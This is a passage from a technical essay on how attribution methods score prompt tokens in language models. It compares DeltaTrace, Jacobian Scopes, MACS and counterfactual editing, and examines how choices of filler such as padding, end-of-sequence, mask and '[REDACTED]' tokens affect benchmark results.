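A token's score is therefore its share of the effect of removing everything at once, and it may differ from its leave-one-out score. One of the paper's test questions requires the model to find a film through a voice actor and then name the film's director. Suppose that deleting either the sentence about the actor or the sentence about the director makes the response less likely by 4 units, and that deleting both has the same effect. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 4, while DeltaTrace divides a total of 4 between them. If two sentences state the same fact, leave-one-out may give both a score of zero, but DeltaTrace can still give each a share. The size of each share depends on DeltaTrace's rules for dividing the effect, since it never runs the model with only one of the two sentences missing.

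The choice of filler affects the total. Developers commonly put an end-of-text token between unrelated documents in the pretraining data, so a long run of these tokens might make a model ignore the text before it, including an instruction. ΔF would then include the effect of losing the instruction. In many chat models, the end-of-sequence token also marks the end of a turn, so a passage filled with it would contain hundreds of turn endings. Start and end tokens can also act as attention sinks, which is why *Jacobian Scopes* advises against using them as fillers.

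The main test in *DeltaTrace* replaces the highest-scoring tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, the same filler the method uses, in 20 steps and measures how quickly the score of the stored response falls. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. Sharing a filler with the test may have helped it. The test also replaces every rise in the curve with the lowest value reached so far, which hides cases where removing more tokens makes the response more likely again. Such rises could be a sign that the filler has effects of its own.

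Another set of tests measured how much of the known evidence was among the highest-scoring tokens, without removing any tokens. In each of six tasks that hide facts in a long text, DeltaTrace found the most evidence. In four tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, it found 88% on average, compared with 77% for FlashTrace, the paper's main baseline. The match with the filler therefore can't fully explain DeltaTrace's success.

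The two kinds of test also ranked DeltaTrace and FlashTrace differently. When the model had to retrieve the values of two, four or eight keys, DeltaTrace always found more of the evidence (67% against 46% with two keys), but FlashTrace did better for all three in the test that replaced tokens with end-of-sequence tokens. Evidently, the tokens whose replacement most damages a response don't always contain the answer.

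Replacing tokens has a clear advantage over attention masking because it also works in models where few layers have pairwise attention weights. The researchers repeated their tests on Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with recurrent layers. DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks in the test with end-of-sequence tokens, and found more of the marked evidence on all 11 tasks that had it.

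### One benchmark with two fillers

The methods in *Jacobian Scopes* score tokens without removing them. They measure how strongly a tiny change in a token's embedding affects some property of the model's next prediction. Semantic Scope uses the logit of one word. Fisher Scope uses the direction of change that most affects the probabilities of all possible next words. Temperature Scope uses the length of the model's final vector, which affects how confident the prediction is.

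The researchers tested these scores by setting the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5, 10 and 20% of tokens to zero and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They used 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a story passage, and IWSLT2017, where it must predict the last word of an English translation from German. They then repeated the test with padding tokens that the models could attend to.

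The table shows the fall in log-probability, combined over the three shares of removed tokens. A larger fall is better. "Established" is the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input, and "Scope" is the best of the three new methods. The standard errors are 0.03 or less.

| Model and dataset | Zeros: random | Zeros: established | Zeros: Scope | Padding: random | Padding: established | Padding: Scope |
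|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 0.41 | 1.61 | 1.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B, translation | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 1.46 | 1.53 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | 0.23 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 1.37 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, translation | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | 0.35 | 1.72 | 1.86 | 0.51 | 2.06 | 2.34 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 0.43 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
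| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 2.02 |
| Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA | 0.42 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | 0.41 | 1.36 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| Gemma-3 4B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.70 | 1.81 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.34 | 1.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

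On LLaMA and Qwen, the best Scope outperforms the established methods whichever filler replaces the tokens, and the ranking of all the methods stays the same apart from ties and near-ties. But padding causes larger falls than zeros do, even when the tokens are chosen at random.

On Gemma, the ranking of the methods changes when padding replaces zeros. With padding, the methods are nearly tied on the 1B model. On LAMBADA, integrated gradients is by far that model's worst method with zeros (0.69, against at least 1.56 for the others) but ties for the best with padding. On the 4B model's translations, switching from zeros to padding moves Temperature Scope from last of the five methods to first, and integrated gradients from first to a tie for last.

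*Jacobian Scopes* concludes that its main result holds when the filler changes, because a Scope is best or tied for best in all 12 comparisons with padding. This is accurate, but several of the ties on Gemma come from a test that hardly distinguishes the methods. In the 1B Gemma model's translations, padding random tokens does about 82% as much damage as padding the tokens the best method chose. In the 4B model, padding does little damage whichever tokens it replaces.

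Integrated gradients clearly beat the Scopes only on the 4B model's translations, and only with zeros, which are also its baseline. This match between method and test could explain the win, especially since the win disappears with padding. But the match didn't help integrated gradients on the 1B model, where it did worst with zeros.

The padding tokens used as fillers also differ between the model families. LLaMA has one reserved for fine-tuning, Gemma has its own, and Qwen's is also its end-of-text token. The researchers therefore used an end token on Qwen despite their concern about sinks, and the ranking held there. This gives some indirect support to DeltaTrace's choice of filler, which its researchers tested only on Qwen models.

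### Hiding parts of a passage

Lan and colleagues developed MACS, which scores a prompt token by how consistently it receives strong attention across all layers. Like the Scopes, it removes tokens only in its evaluation. For 350 questions about short passages, they hid up to 20% of a passage's tokens from attention and had Llama-3.1-8B generate the response again. They did this once starting with the highest-scoring tokens and once starting with the lowest-scoring ones, and subtracted the results:

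relevance gain = average result, lowest scores hidden first − average result, highest scores hidden first

If hiding any token does the same amount of damage, that damage cancels in the subtraction, but it still affects the result of a test that removes only the top-ranked tokens.

Before subtraction, the new responses kept 93% of the original ROUGE-L score on average when the lowest-scoring tokens were hidden first, both for MACS and for AttnLRP, a method that propagates relevance backwards through the model. Hiding the highest-scoring tokens first reduced this to 62% and 61%. Attention masking therefore seems to do little harm by itself in this model, at least when it hides no more than a fifth of the passage and leaves the instruction and the start of the prompt visible.

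Lan and colleagues describe changing the attention mask during generation so that later steps cannot attend to a hidden token. To remove the token completely, the mask must also be in place when the model first processes the prompt.

### Deleting a sentence or writing "[REDACTED]"

Zero embeddings, padding and attention masking require access to the model's internals. People who can only send text to a model have to edit the prompt, and whole sentences are the most natural unit to remove. A prompt that contains search results or a long document usually still makes sense with one sentence missing. Removing one sentence at a time also keeps the number of model runs manageable, since a document of 100 sentences and 2,500 tokens takes 100 runs instead of 2,500.

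A sentence can get a low score because another sentence contains the same fact, or because the model can answer without the document. Deleting all the sentences at once helps to separate these cases. If the stored response is still about as likely with an empty document, it probably didn't depend on the document. If the response becomes much less likely, although no single deletion had any effect, the document probably contains the evidence more than once.

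Scoring a stored response requires its log-probability under the altered prompt. Some services return probabilities only for text the model has just generated, and others return none. Users of these services have to generate new responses and compare them, which adds random variation unless the model always picks its most likely token.

One can replace a single word in the prompt with a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]". Replacing "not" in "The film is not good" gives "The film is [REDACTED] good", which shows that a word is missing, whereas deleting "not" would turn the sentence into praise. A model trained on many redacted documents has probably learned something about what the placeholder means. But the placeholder is still ordinary text and usually takes up several tokens, which shifts the positions of later words. It also suggests that somebody hid the word on purpose, so the model may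 comment on the redaction or decline to answer. This makes the stored response less likely even if the missing word was irrelevant.

A prompt can include an explanation of the placeholder for an instruction-tuned model, such as "Words marked [REDACTED] are missing". The explanation should be in both the original and the altered prompt, because otherwise the difference between the two runs includes its effect. Replacing a few plainly irrelevant words with the placeholder also shows how far it lowers the score by itself. This check is needed because Sridhar and colleagues found that another written placeholder, "UNKWORDS", skewed a Llama model's answers to exam questions much more than attention masking did.

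### Rewriting words to change the answer

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, test an attribution without fillers, by replacing its highest-scoring tokens with new words that make the model give a different answer. The fewer tokens they have to replace, the better they rate the attribution.

A second language model, the editor, writes the new words. To train it, they hide 5 to 50% of the tokens in a text and give the editor the text with gaps, its label and the original, so that it learns to fill the gaps to suit a given label. In the test, they hide the 10% of tokens with the highest scores and ask the editor for a text with the opposite label. For our film review, it might replace "superb" with "dreadful". If the explained model's answer stays the same, they hide another 10%, up to 50% in total.

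They measured how unlikely the resulting texts were under two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned for the task and one trained to follow instructions in general. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original film-review sentences, so about 1% of ordinary sentences should fail this test. The table shows the percentage of altered texts that failed on the instruction-tuned model, with a column for each attribution method used to choose the tokens.

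| What replaced the tokens | Gradient length | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the editor Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Text from the editor Pythia-2.8B | 2.6 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Text from the editor GPT-J-6B | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Attention set to zero | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Mask token | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Unknown token | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |

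The written texts are clearly the most familiar. Deletion does better than the special tokens, and better than setting attention to zero in two of the three columns. Hase and colleagues found almost the reverse for BERT, where attention masking and the mask token did the least harm.

However, Hase and colleagues measured whether a classifier still found the right label, while Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how well the model could predict the text itself. A symbol that never appears in ordinary text is bound to be unlikely, so the high figures for the mask and unknown tokens are weak evidence of what the model does after reading them. Missing context can also make familiar words hard to predict. Hiding "New" in "New York", for example, makes "York" more surprising.

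On the fine-tuned version of Gemma, no replacement produced more than 2.3% unfamiliar texts. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this to mean that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to altered inputs. But the figure for the mask token was between 0.0 and 0.5%, which is lower than the 1% expected for untouched sentences. The measure probably isn't working if it rates texts full of mask tokens as more normal than the originals. Fine-tuning for labels may have made the model worse at judging how likely a text is.

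Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also found that rankings of the attribution methods were consistent across the three editors but significantly different with other replacements. For the fine-tuned model on film-review sentences, with the smallest editor, the average share of hidden tokens was 33.5% when tokens were chosen by gradient length, 35.5% by leave-one-out, 44.1% by KernelSHAP, 45.7% by integrated gradients and 44.6% at random. Integrated gradients did no better than chance, but this is a poor test of the method because it used a zero baseline and only five points along the line, while Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20.

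The consistency between editors is an advantage, but a counterfactual text doesn't represent an absent word. "Dreadful" adds evidence for the opposite label, so the test finds words whose replacement can change the answer, which need not be the words the model relied on. For example, an editor could try to change the answer by filling the gap in "The acting is superb ___ the plot is thin" with "yet sadly", even though the original "but" may have had little effect on the answer.

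### Language models trained to fill in masks

Diffusion language models generate text by filling in masks, so they have a mask token. In training, a random share of the tokens is masked, and the model learns to predict the originals. Guide Labs, which developed the diffusion model Steerling-8B, argues in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the mask token therefore becomes a learned representation of "no information at this position". On this view, replacing a prompt token with a mask gives the model a kind of input it was trained on, which isn't possible with an ordinary decoder-only model.

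The argument is right that training gives the token a meaning. As with BERT, however, the loss rewards the model for guessing what a mask hides, so the meaning is closer to "some word belongs here" than to "no word here". If the model's predictions are consistent with one another, masking a prompt word i gives

p(response | prompt with i masked) = Σ_w p(w | rest of prompt) · p(response | prompt with w in position i)

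This is marginalization in which the model itself supplies the plausible words, and it takes one run instead of many. It therefore also gives low scores to words that can be predicted from the context.

It is less certain that the masked prompts resemble those in training. Steerling-8B divides a text into blocks and draws a separate value of t between 0 and 1 for each. In a block of n tokens, the probability of exactly k masks is

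∫₀¹ C(n, k) · tᵏ · (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dt = 1 / (n + 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. Every number of masks from none to all is therefore equally likely, and a block with a single mask is as common as one that is half masked.

A longer prompt covers several blocks, and leave-one-out needs all of them to be nearly complete at once. For ten blocks, the probability that the average t is below 0.05 is

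0.5¹⁰ / 10! ≈ 0.0000000003

or about one in four billion. With a single value of t for the whole text, as in standard masked diffusion models, it would be one in twenty. A nearly full mask over all ten blocks, which is what integrated gradients needs if its baseline masks the whole prompt, is just as rare as an almost complete prompt. Masking a whole sentence is unusual in another way, because training masks tokens independently of one another, and so rarely hides a run of twenty words while leaving the words around it intact.

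Rare patterns needn't be a problem. A complete ten-block prompt is even rarer in this kind of training, yet people use the model with complete prompts all the time. According to Guide Labs, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of comparable open models, so it evidently works on contexts with far fewer masks than most of those it was trained on. One more mask may make little difference. Later training on instructions could change this if it masks only the responses, because the model would adapt to complete prompts and a prompt containing a mask would again be less typical of its training.

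Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the mask token works as intended in prompts. One test would be to mask words that have no bearing on a response and see whether the response's probability stays the same. Another would be to mask whole prompts of different lengths and see whether the output stays close to what the model produces without any prompt. Both tests also work for the fillers used in ordinary decoder-only models, so they would also show how much the special training improves on those fillers.
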